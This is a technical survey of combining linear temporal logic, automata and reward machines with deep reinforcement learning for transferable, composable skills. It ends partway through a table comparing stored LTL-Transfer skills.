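# Temporal-Logic Specifications and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Transferable Skills

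## Reinforcement learning, temporal logic and automata

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, is a formal language for describing how things unfold over time. To combine the two, researchers write the agent's task as an LTL formula, called a specification, and translate it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks how much of the task the agent has completed. They then train the agent on rewards tied to the automaton's progress. The main attraction is that the agent can reuse skills. Skills learned from a hand-written reward often transfer poorly to another task, but formulas share parts, so an agent that can already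 reach a green zone while avoiding a yellow one has a skill that could help with any longer task containing that step.

### Learning from reward

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent in state s picks an action a, moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and receives the reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

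A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum of rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late is worth 0.81. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For an optimal policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write as

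Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Anyone who knows these values knows how to act: in every state, take the action with the highest Q.

The classic algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table of Q-values and, after every step, moves the relevant entry slightly towards the right-hand side of the equation. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, because no table can list every camera image or every combination of joint angles. The table version provably converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but the network version has no such guarantee. Many of the temporal-logic methods use a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts a policy network directly.

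### What a reward on the current state leaves out

An agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with a green cell on its left and a blue cell on its right. Its task is "first green, then blue", so it has to go left the first time it is in the middle cell and right the second time. But a policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value always chooses the same action in the middle cell, whatever happened before. If green gives more reward, the agent moves back and forth between the middle and green forever. If blue gives more, it never visits green. If both give the same reward, the two actions have equal Q-values. Choosing between them at random will eventually complete the task, but it earns no more reward than visiting only blue.

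"Blue, after green" describes the agent's history, which the state does not record. Researchers call a reward that depends on history non-Markovian. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove already argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the Markov assumption is often wrong for rewards in particular. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should make coffee when somebody asks for it. If the state does not record the request, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much a cup costs. The solution is to add the missing information to the state, in this case a variable that is true while a request is open.

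In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in one of three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, or an ordering over trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They prove that, under each definition, some tasks have no Markov reward function that captures them. In one example, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal makes the unacceptable one optimal too. A Markov reward can therefore fail even when no history is missing, whereas temporal logic and automata repair the failures that missing history causes.

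### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are statements about the current state that are either true or false, such as "the robot is in the green zone". A labelling function L maps each state s to L(s), the set of propositions true in s. As the agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, it produces the trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a formula is true or false of this trace. Most work assumes that the labelling function is given and free of errors. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik et al., 2026), a set of test environments, computes the labels for navigation tasks by checking the robot's true position against the zones.

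The grammar is short. If p is an atomic proposition and φ and ψ are formulas, then so are:

- true, p, ¬φ ("not φ") and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ");
- X φ ("φ holds at the next step");
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ").

The other operators can be defined from these. "Or" comes from "not" and "and" in the usual way. F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates true U φ, and G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

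What follows relies mostly on the operator "until" (U), whose meaning differs slightly from everyday use. A trace satisfies φ U ψ at step i if ψ holds at some step j, at i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. This means ψ must eventually occur. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) interprets ¬a U b as describing exactly the trajectories on which b becomes true at some step and a is false at all earlier steps. An agent that avoids a forever without reaching b therefore fails, but the formula allows the agent to touch a after it has reached b.

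If each coloured zone is a proposition, F blue means "reach blue" and G ¬yellow means "never enter yellow". The corridor task is F (green ∧ F blue), which means "reach green, and at that point or later reach blue".

These formulas differ in when an observer can tell whether they hold. F blue is satisfied as soon as the robot enters blue. One step into yellow falsifies G ¬yellow, but no finite trace can confirm it. No finite trace can confirm or refute G F green, which requires the robot to visit green again and again without end. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) gives the agent a reward of 1 when its trace satisfies the formula, −1 when the trace falsifies it, and 0 at all other steps. This works for tasks an agent can finish, particularly those expressed in co-safe LTL, where every satisfying trace has a finite beginning that already guarantees success, or in LTLf, which interprets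 formulas over finite traces. Under the same scheme, the reward for G F green is always 0.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) singles out three kinds of infinite-horizon task. Persistence means reaching a condition and keeping it forever, as in F G green. Recurrence means returning to a condition infinitely often, as in G F green. Response means that whenever one event happens, the agent must then complete something else. A delivery robot's standing orders resemble recurrence and response tasks.

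### One formula, worked through

Take this specification:

¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue))

This formula requires the agent to reach green, then blue, and to stay out of yellow until it has reached both. If the zones do not overlap, at most one proposition is true at a time, and the automaton for the formula has four states.

The automaton starts in q₀, where the whole task remains. Entering green moves it to q₁, entering yellow moves it to q₃, and anything else, including blue, leaves it in q₀. In q₁, the remaining task is ¬yellow U blue. Entering blue moves the automaton to q₂, entering yellow moves it to q₃, and anything else leaves it in q₁. State q₂ is the accepting state, where the task is complete, and q₃ is the failure state. The automaton cannot leave either one. States q₀ and q₁ each correspond to one reach-avoid subgoal, which is to make a single proposition true while keeping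 others false. The subgoal is "reach green, avoid yellow" in q₀ and "reach blue, avoid yellow" in q₁.

Suppose now that the robot wanders into blue first, leaves it, finds green and returns to blue.

| Step | Zone the robot is in | Automaton state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | q₀ |
| 1 | blue | q₀ |
| 2 | none | q₀ |
| 3 | green | q₁ |
| 4 | none | q₁ |
| 5 | blue | q₂ |

The visit to blue at step 1 does not count because the robot had not yet visited green. If the robot had crossed yellow at step 4, the automaton would have moved to q₃, and the episode would have failed even if the robot had visited blue later.

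The automaton relies on the assumption that the colours do not overlap. If green and blue overlapped, a robot entering the shared area would satisfy both parts of the formula at once, and the automaton would need an extra arrow from q₀ to q₂. If blue and yellow overlapped, entering both at once from q₁ would count as success, because "until" restricts only the steps before blue. Ruling out overlap also reduces the number of possible labels for four colours from 16 to five, counting "none".

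The automaton supplies the memory that the corridor agent lacked. To use it, we form the product of the environment and the automaton, which is a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, q). Taking action a in (s, q) leads to (s′, q′) with the environment's probability p(s′ | s, a), where q′ is the state the automaton moves to from q when it reads the label of s′. (Jackermeier and Abate use the label of the state the agent is leaving, which shifts the automaton's transitions by one step.) The reward is 1 for entering q₂ and 0 otherwise. It depends only on the current pair and the next one, so it is Markovian again in the product.

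In the corridor, which has no yellow cell, pairing the middle cell with q₀ and with q₁ gives two product states with different best actions. With γ = 0.9 and the automaton in q₀, the agent does best to go left. It reaches blue on its third move, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81, whereas going right first delays success to the fifth move, for a return of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. With the automaton in q₁, going right gives a return of 1 on the first move, while going left gives only 0.81.

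Three cells and four automaton states make at most 12 pairs. Nobody could write out the product for a robot with continuous coordinates, but as Jackermeier and Abate point out, it is enough to track the current automaton state and update it from the labels at each step.

### Reward machines and endless tasks

A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions also give rewards. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for their examples, it has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, and two functions. Both functions take the current machine state and the current label; one returns the next machine state and the other returns a numerical reward. In their general form, each machine state outputs a reward function rather than a single number, and that function may also depend on the details of the agent's movement. The four-state automaton above becomes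 a reward machine if we assign a reward of 1 to the transition from q₁ to q₂ and 0 to all the others.

Their running example is a grid-based office in which an agent must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent reaches the coffee, then moves to a second. From there, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as having just enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward into a Markovian one, so that standard algorithms apply. It also notes that the usual machine gives fixed rewards, while some real rewards are noisy, like the value of ore of varying purity, so its stochastic version draws rewards from a probability distribution.

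Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can distinguish two histories only if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns with sequence, choice and repetition) can tell them apart. A reward machine therefore cannot base rewards on an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a state.

Their larger point is that programmers usually write the reward function themselves and then hide it from the learner for no good reason. A learner that has the machine can learn more from each experience. Suppose the corridor agent steps from the middle into blue while the machine is in q₀ and earns nothing. Under the machine's transitions, the same step would have earned 1 in q₁, so the agent can learn from that imagined case as well as from the real one. The authors call such imagined cases counterfactual experiences. They also use the machine to split a task into parts and to add intermediate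 rewards.

An endless task has no final state to reward, so researchers usually use a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run exactly when the run visits accepting states infinitely often. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) translates any LTL formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, a type with restricted nondeterminism. The method tracks the automaton's state alongside the environment's and derives the reward from the automaton's accepting condition.

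Experiments on endless tasks have to end at some point, so Guo and colleagues score these tasks by the number of visits to accepting states before the episode ends. This number is a proxy for satisfying the formula, and there are also limits on what a learner can be guaranteed to achieve on such tasks.

### Four things that "transfer" can mean

Transfer learning uses knowledge from one or more source tasks to improve learning or the resulting performance on a target task. The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that source and target may differ in any component of the MDP: states, actions, rewards, dynamics or starting conditions. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) sorts methods by what they assume stays the same. For tasks in temporal logic, four kinds of change recur, and a method's success with one is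 weak evidence that it will handle the others.

Researchers have most often studied transfer to a new formula over known propositions. For example, an agent trained with green, blue and yellow receives an order or combination of them that it has never met. In the product of environment and automaton, only the automaton changes. The transfer is zero-shot if the agent carries out the new formula without further training. Vaezipoor and colleagues train and test in this setting, on families of tasks so large (one has more than 5 × 10³⁹ members) that almost every test formula is new.

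New propositions pose a separate problem. Before an agent can use a formula containing the word "purple", it must connect that word to what its sensors report, a step known as grounding, and an agent that has never encountered a purple zone has not done this. Vaezipoor and colleagues report some preliminary experiments on this problem but leave it mostly open, and five years later Guo and colleagues still list adaptation to unseen propositions among the underexplored problems.

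The environment may also change while the formula and its vocabulary stay the same. For example, the zones may be in different places, they may move, or the floor may be more slippery. The automaton is then unchanged, but the transition probabilities differ. Papers can easily overstate success at this kind of transfer, because several standard test environments randomize the layout at the start of every training episode. A new layout drawn from the same distribution is therefore similar to those the agent trained on, and changed dynamics are a harder test.

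Last, the agent may get a new state and action space, usually because it has a new body or new sensors. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes two robot arms, one with three links and one with four, that perform the same task. Their state and action spaces have different numbers of dimensions, so a policy for one arm cannot run unchanged on the other. The specification can still carry over if somebody supplies a labelling function for the new body, because "the gripper is in the green zone" means the same for both arms.

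### The recurring test worlds

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from four simulated environments. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark that runs six methods under the same conditions, describes all four.

- LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random cells, on which the agent moves one cell at a time and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge.
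- ZoneEnv is a walled plane 6.6 metres across, where a simple wheeled or sliding "point" robot steers among eight circular zones, two in each of four colours, with the help of simulated distance sensors.
- FrankaZoneEnv, the robot-arm version, has a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm move its gripper through coloured virtual spheres of 7 cm radius, eight of them unless the experimenter asks for more.
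- Warehouse, which comes from Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, has a point robot carry vases and crates between marked regions.

In JAXOLOTL's versions of the first three environments, letters and zones never overlap, so the running example behaves exactly as in the table above. In Warehouse, however, a robot can hold a vase and a crate while standing in region A, which makes three propositions true at once. Warehouse has five propositions, with 16 reachable combinations. Guo and colleagues also have a version of ZoneEnv with drifting zones, which can overlap for a while and then separate.

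## Combining learned skills by combining their value functions

An agent that has learned separately to reach green and to reach blue has a set of Q-values for each goal. One approach to transfer is to compute new skills from these Q-values instead of learning them. This takes very little computation compared with further trial and error, which matters because even a few skills have a great many logical combinations. The approach can fail because each Q-value is based on the assumption that the agent will act optimally for one goal from then on, and the best way to reach one goal may rule out reaching the other.

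### Adding the Q-values of two specifications

In *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) train each skill in the product of the environment and the skill's automaton. Their specification language resembles co-safe LTL, but its basic statements are numerical conditions on the state, such as "the distance to green is less than half a metre".

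The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its move satisfies the condition on an arrow leading out of the current automaton state, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, ¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue)), it would earn 1 for entering green in q₀ and another 1 for entering blue in q₁, so it gets feedback before it finishes the task. Because the definition counts every outgoing arrow, a designer must leave out those into the failure state q₃, or the agent will earn reward for entering yellow.

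Training produces one function Q(s, q, a). Holding q fixed and always taking the action with the highest value gives a policy for that stage of the task. The robot heads for green when q is q₀ and for blue when q is q₁.

Now suppose the agent has learned two specifications, φ₁ and φ₂, and somebody orders φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Li and colleagues build a product automaton, whose states are pairs (u, v) of a state from the first automaton and a state from the second. It accepts when both parts accept, and it leaves a pair as soon as at least one part moves on. The reward for a step is therefore 1 if the first automaton advances, or the second, or both. Adding the two separate rewards would count a step on which both advance twice, so

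reward = (1 if the first advances) + (1 if the second advances) − (1 if both advance).

Discounting these rewards, adding them up and averaging over trajectories preserves the equation, which gives

Q = Q₁ + Q₂ − Q₁∧₂,

where Q₁∧₂ counts only the steps on which both automata advance.

### One policy or two

The identity holds for any single policy, because all four terms then average over the same trajectories. But the agent has stored values for two different policies, with Q₁ for the one that is best for φ₁ and Q₂ for the one that is best for φ₂.

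In a small example, an agent has to reach two goals and must first choose between actions X and Y. Action X leads to a fork with two one-way branches, each ending at one of the goals. Action Y leads to a path that passes through both goals.

| First action | Value for goal 1 alone | Value for goal 2 alone | Sum | Best real value for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

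The sum favours X, although an agent that takes X can reach only one goal. The identity still holds, but the two values being added come from different policies. After X, a policy that takes the first branch has values 0.8 and 0, and one that takes the second has values 0 and 0.8, so no policy has 0.8 for both. In general, the best value for each goal is at least as high as any shared policy's value for it, so the sum can overestimate what a shared policy achieves but never underestimate it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is optimistic and use it only as a starting point.

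Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Initialise: set Q to Q₁ + Q₂.
2. Compensate: learn Q₁∧₂ from the experience stored while training the two skills, and subtract it.
3. Fine-tune: continue Q-learning on the same stored experience, with the true reward for the combined task.

The second step does not help the agent at the fork, because it corrects for double counting when both automata advance at once, and here the agent never reaches both goals in the same step. The third step does help. A single Bellman update that looks one step past X lowers X's value from 1.6 to 0.8, because the 0.8 for goal 1 belongs to one branch and the 0.8 for goal 2 to the other.

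Fine-tuning needs suitable data but no new interaction with the environment. Li and colleagues reason that an agent trained on φ₁ and on φ₂ has explored the regions that satisfy each, and hence those that satisfy both. This is plausible for physical locations, but less certain for situations that arise only when the agent has finished one task and is partway through the other, since these may not occur in either training run.

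### The grid world and the kitchen

The first experiment uses an 8 × 10 grid where the agent's chosen action is carried out with probability 0.8 and otherwise replaced by a random one. One skill visits regions a and b, and the other visits region c. Li and colleagues divided each skill's Q-values by their maximum to put both sets on the same scale, then added them. The sum alone gave the optimal policy for visiting all three regions. This is an easy case for the method because the regions do not overlap, which makes Q₁∧₂ zero, and the open grid has no one-way branches.

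The second experiment takes place in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with 39 receptacles and 17 objects that the agent can pick up. The agent has 62 actions: pick, put, open, close, look up, look down, and one "navigate" action for each of the 56 items. Navigation always succeeds, so the experiment tests high-level decisions rather than motor control. One skill puts the apple in the fridge, and the other puts a user-chosen object into a user-chosen receptacle. The combined task requires both in one episode, and its product automaton has 23 nodes and 110 edges.

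The composed policy considerably outperformed one trained from scratch on the combined task. Initialisation alone gave a decent policy, compensation added little, and fine-tuning improved the result by a wide margin. Li and colleagues suggest that compensation mattered little because the agent was rarely, if ever, in a state that advanced both automata. The comparison shows the benefit of already having both skills when a new task arrives, but not that composition requires less training overall, because the composed policy also relied on the training for those skills.

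The kitchen results also depended on how detailed the specification was. With the least detailed formula for the apple task, the agent never learned the skill because rewards were too rare. More detailed formulas raised the success rate, as did a small penalty for failed actions. The researchers argue that the automaton also makes a composed skill easier to inspect and can guarantee safety if safety is part of the specification.

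### A separate value for every goal

The sum failed at the fork because a Q-value does not record which goal the agent is heading for. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) store that information in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*. They consider tasks in one environment that end when the agent reaches a goal state and chooses to stop there. The tasks share the same deterministic dynamics and the same rewards before the end, and differ only in which goals give a high final reward and which give a low one. Each task can therefore be described by a list of wanted goals.

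In this setting, "and" means that a single final state must satisfy both specifications, as in "fetch an object that is blue and square". This is narrower than the meaning Li and colleagues use, which lets an agent satisfy the two specifications at different times.

Ordinary Q-values are not enough even for this narrower "and", because they reflect only the most valuable reachable goal, which is usually the nearest. An extended value function Q(s, g, a) replaces them. It gives the value of action a when the agent is heading for goal g, with a heavy penalty for ending at any other goal. Suppose four rooms each have a goal at the centre, and the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 2 for reaching a wanted goal and −0.1 for reaching an unwanted one. The agent has learned two tasks, "go to a top room" and "go to a left room", and is standing in the top right room.

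| Goal | Steps away | "Top room" | "Left room" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Top left | 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bottom right | 8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Bottom left | 13 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −1.4 |

An ordinary value function for "top room" would contain only the 1.7 for the top right, with no value for the top left. With the full table, the agent can solve "top and left" by taking the smaller of the two tasks' values for each goal, then heading for the goal with the highest result, which is the top left. For "or", it takes the larger value instead. For "not", it adds the values from a task where every goal is wanted and a task where none is, then subtracts the original value.

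Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these rules give exactly the optimal values. The best route to a given goal is the same in every task because the tasks differ only in the final reward. The two numbers in each row therefore come from the same policy, which rules out the mismatch that made the sum wrong at the fork.

With K well-chosen base tasks, an agent can express up to 2^(2^K) combinations, so the two tasks in the example are enough for 16. In a version with 40 goals, the agent needed seven base tasks, while an earlier method that could express only "or" needed 40. The rules also worked with neural networks in a simple video game. An agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

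Six years later, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, showed that even the base tasks are unnecessary. Each row of the table has only two possible values, one for when the goal is wanted and one for when it is not. An agent can learn all of these values from two tasks, one in which every goal is wanted and one in which none is. It can then assemble any other task by looking up the right value for each goal. In their experiments, learning more base tasks did not improve final performance. This reduces the training needed, and it also shows that the many abilities the agent appears to gain come from having learned to reach every goal separately, since the logic only selects among them.

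### What chance does to the rules

The proof requires deterministic dynamics. Suppose one action leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with equal probability, while a second action leads to goal 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to neither goal. If reaching either goal gives a reward of 1, the first action is worth 1 and the second 0.7. But for an agent trying to reach only one of the goals, the first action is worth at most 0.5, whichever goal that is. Taking the larger of the two single-goal values therefore still gives at most 0.5, and the composed policy wrongly picks the second action. This underestimate is the opposite of the error in the fork example, where summing the values overestimated an action.

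Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some stochastic environments, every non-empty set of wanted goals has a different best action. With n goals, that requires 2^n − 1 different actions, and no small set of stored policies can supply them all.

How much this matters in practice depends on how random the environment is. The 2020 experiments found composed policies identical or very close to optimal even with some randomness. In a 16-goal grid, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof increased the probability of a move slipping in another direction from 0 to 0.5. Composed policies stayed near the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became common. Performance dropped more with the original rules than with the look-up method, perhaps because errors in the learned values build up over a chain of operations. "Not" is the most likely source of this buildup because it combines three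 approximate values, while "and" and "or" each return one of their inputs unchanged.

### How many skills a long-lived agent needs

*Generalisation in Lifelong RL via Logical Composition* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022) considers an agent that receives a stream of tasks from an unknown source and must decide each time whether to reuse old skills or learn a new one. The agent isn't given a formula for the task, so it observes which goals are rewarded and looks for a Boolean expression over its stored tasks that picks out the same goals. If it finds one, it acts on the composed values. Otherwise, it starts from the closest composition to learn a new skill, which it then stores.

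They prove that with |G| goals, the number of stored skills settles between log₂|G|, rounded up, and |G|. For 40 goals, an agent needs between 6 and 40 skills to cover about a trillion possible tasks. The lower figure applies to an agent that receives an ideal set of base tasks first, and the higher one to an agent whose first 40 tasks each have a different single goal. In a simulation with 40 goals and a 10% chance of slipping, agents that received random tasks learned almost as fast as those with the ideal order. These limits apply to agents that build new tasks from Boolean expressions over old ones, whereas the look-up method needs only two value functions, as long as each goal is wanted in one and unwanted in the other.

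A second bound concerns how well the reused skills perform. As Nangue Tasse (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition*, states it for deterministic environments, the error in the composed values is at most

d · (R_max − R_min) + ε.

Here ε is the error in the stored values, R_max and R_min are the high and low final rewards, and d is 0 if the new task is a logical combination of old ones and 1 otherwise. Composition therefore adds no error of its own when d is 0.

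The guarantee is much weaker when the dynamics are random. The bound multiplies the error by 2/(1 − γ), first adding R_max − R_min to the error if the task has more than one wanted goal. With γ = 0.9 and final rewards of 0 and 1, the bound for a task with two wanted goals is at least 20. No return in such a task can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here.

In one experiment, an agent had to fetch objects of five colours and three shapes, which makes 15 goals and 32,768 tasks. After learning four base tasks, it solved three new ones without further training. Another agent had learned to fetch yellow objects but had learned nothing about boxes. Given the task of fetching a yellow box, it correctly inferred that the target was at least yellow, did better from the start than an agent with no skills, and then learned the rest of the task. These results are averages over only four runs. The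 bounds also cover only tasks that end at a single goal, and Nangue Tasse leaves extending them to temporal tasks for future work.

### Skill Machines

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2024) applies the Boolean rules to tasks with several steps. It first explains why a learned skill can be hard to reuse. An agent that has learned to go to a button will drive through any blue region on its way, so that skill doesn't work for "go to a button without entering blue". Training a separate skill for every such variation is impractical, because even three propositions give 256 Boolean conditions that a step might require the agent to reach, and another 256 that it might have to maintain on the way.

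The solution is a set of skill primitives, one for each proposition and one for each constraint, where a constraint is a proposition whose value the agent may have to keep unchanged. The agent's state records which constraints it has broken so far, and an extra action lets it stop. The goal it reaches consists of the propositions true when it stops and the constraints it broke on the way, so "at the button, having crossed blue" and "at the button, having avoided blue" are different goals. Because all primitives share the same states and dynamics, as the Boolean rules require, the agent can compose "button, and not blue, and blue not crossed" without further training.

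The agent may have to store values for many goals. Five propositions and five constraints allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 goals, although the agent only keeps values for those it has reached.

The temporal part comes from a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for completing the task. Before the agent moves, the method computes the value of every transition in the machine by repeated Bellman updates, without using the environment. For the running example with γ = 0.9, the transition on blue in q₁ has value 1, the transition on green in q₀ has value 0.9, and both transitions on yellow have value 0. In each machine state, the agent composes a skill that reaches the condition on the highest-value transition and avoids the conditions on all transitions with value 0. In q₀, this gives "reach green, avoid yellow". A skill machine computes the policy for such a subgoal from its primitives, whereas other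 methods train a policy that takes the subgoal as input.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that some choice of composed skills acts optimally for any task, although the theorem does not provide a way to find it. They also prove that the skills the planning procedure chooses will complete the task, though perhaps not by the shortest route, if the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can, from any state of the environment, achieve the condition on every transition. The second requirement excludes the one-way branches behind action X.

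The main test is a grid-based office with ten propositions and one constraint, not to break decorations. The agent trained its 11 primitives once, for 100,000 steps, and used them for four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms and return to the first, all without breaking anything. Ordinary Q-learning failed on this task even with 400,000 steps. Of the methods compared with the skill machine, only a hierarchical one that learned a separate skill for each machine transition succeeded. The skill machine performed near-optimally with no training on the task itself. When it was not optimal, adding ordinary Q-learning, with the composed skill guiding exploration, gave the best results of any method.

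In a video game with 84 × 84 pixel images, skill machines performed close to optimally on average over 100 runs. On the two hardest tasks, small errors in the primitives compounded and sometimes caused failure. For a simulated robot with continuous movement, the evidence is sample paths for six tasks, which show that the method can work there but not how often.

Two further tests break the reachability condition on purpose. The office has more than one coffee machine, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues turned one into a trap that the agent could not leave. When the task was to deliver coffee to the office, the agent headed for the nearest machine and failed whenever that machine was the trap.

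The other test specified the same delivery differently, requiring the agent to eventually reach the office, but not before it has reached coffee. As with overlapping zones in the running example, the automaton for this formula includes a shortcut for a place that is both coffee machine and office. No such place exists in the environment, but the planner uses only the reward machine, where finishing in one transition is worth more than finishing in two. The agent therefore tried to reach an impossible goal and failed completely. After additional Q-learning on the new task, it learned the optimal behaviour in both tests.

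## Reaching one subgoal at a time

Researchers can train a policy on the steps of a task instead of composing a policy for each step, as a skill machine does. Specifications can be arbitrarily long, but the reach-avoid subgoals inside them are short and recur. With four colours that never overlap, a subgoal consists of one colour to reach and any subset of the other three to avoid, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals. An agent that has learned all 32 can carry out almost any step that a formula over those colours requires, and the automaton can track their order.

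### From a path to a list of subgoals

The agent completes a task by following a path through the automaton to an accepting state. A depth-first search from the current state finds these paths. The labels on the arrows along a path specify what the agent should reach, and the labels on arrows to states with no route to acceptance specify what it should avoid. The agent can ignore labels that leave the automaton in its current state.

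The running example, ¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue)), has a single path, q₀ → q₁ → q₂, which gives the list "reach green, avoid yellow", then "reach blue, avoid yellow". The agent works on the first subgoal until the automaton moves to q₁, then switches to the second.

For an endless task, the path ends in a loop through an accepting state, and the agent repeats the subgoals on the loop. A formula containing "or" usually has several paths. For example, ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) lets the agent visit blue or magenta before yellow, as long as it stays out of green. Subgoal methods differ mainly in how they choose between these paths and how they keep the agent away from what it must avoid.

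### Planning with one skill per proposition

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate skill for each proposition the agent may have to reach. Each skill is an option, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop, so a planner can treat the whole movement as one long action. The option for green takes the agent to green from anywhere and stops there. For each option, the agent also stores a model of the expected reward along the way (usually negative, such as minus the distance) and the place where the option ends.

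With these models, the agent can plan a new task without further experience of the environment. The planner runs Bellman updates over pairs of an automaton state f and an environment state s. With the settings used in the experiments, and leaving out events beyond the agent's control, the update is

Q(f, s, o) = R(s, o) + max Q(f′, s′, o′),

where R(s, o) is the expected reward of running option o from s, s′ is where the option ends, f′ is the automaton state after reading the label there, and the maximum runs over the next option o′.

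Suppose a parent must either collect a child or buy groceries, and then go home. The school is 2 km from the parent and 10 km from home, while the shop is 4 km from the parent and 3 km from home. A greedy agent, which always picks the nearest permitted subgoal, goes to the school and drives 12 km in total. The planner compares whole routes and chooses the 7 km route through the shop.

Araki and colleagues tested the framework on a delivery task on a grid, a two-jointed arm and a simulated Panda arm that packs objects. The planner needed 10 to 50 rounds of updates for a new task, while the original policy needed tens of thousands of training steps. The greedy agent needed no updates but received less reward on tasks with a choice of route.

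Araki and colleagues also prove that the planned policy is as good as the best policy over individual actions, provided that each subgoal is exactly one state. The arms did not meet this condition because their subgoals were spherical regions. In that case, a reward-machine learner took about ten times as long to train but eventually earned more reward. They suggest that it learned to swing through one region on the way to the next, whereas an option does not take the next subgoal into account.

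The framework is weaker at enforcing avoidance. The agent receives a finite penalty for entering a forbidden area but an infinite one for never finishing, so if the only route to the goal crosses a forbidden yellow area, the best policy crosses it. A designer can reverse this priority by ending the episode at the first violation.

The basic framework also requires the prohibitions to stay the same throughout the task. The running example forbids yellow at both steps, so the same options work for both. If the prohibitions change, as in "reach white while avoiding black, then reach red while avoiding yellow", the designer has to build a separate automaton for the safety rules and train each option for every state of that automaton.

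### Matching a stored skill to a new transition

In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) consider an agent in a Minecraft-like grid that must collect wood, but only after getting an axe. A skill for reaching the axe may take the agent through wood, just as the button skill led through blue regions, so the agent needs to know both where each stored skill leads and what it avoids.

LTL-Transfer obtains this information from policies trained on whole formulas. Each policy has a part for every automaton state. The method labels that part with a condition that stays true while the skill runs, taken from the arrow that keeps the automaton in its current state, and a condition that ends the skill, taken from an outgoing arrow. Liu and colleagues then run the policy repeatedly from every grid cell to estimate how likely the skill is to end as intended.

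When given a new formula, the method compares these conditions with the arrows of that formula's automaton. The table shows what this comparison would give for three stored skills on the arrow from q₀ to q₁ in the running example.

| Skill learned from | True while it runs | Ends on | Usable in q₀? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach green | not green | green | No, it may cross yellow |
| Reach green, avoid yellow and blue | in no zone | green | Yes |
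| Reach green or blue, avoid yellow | in no zone | green or blue | No, it may end on blue, which leaves the automaton in q₀ |

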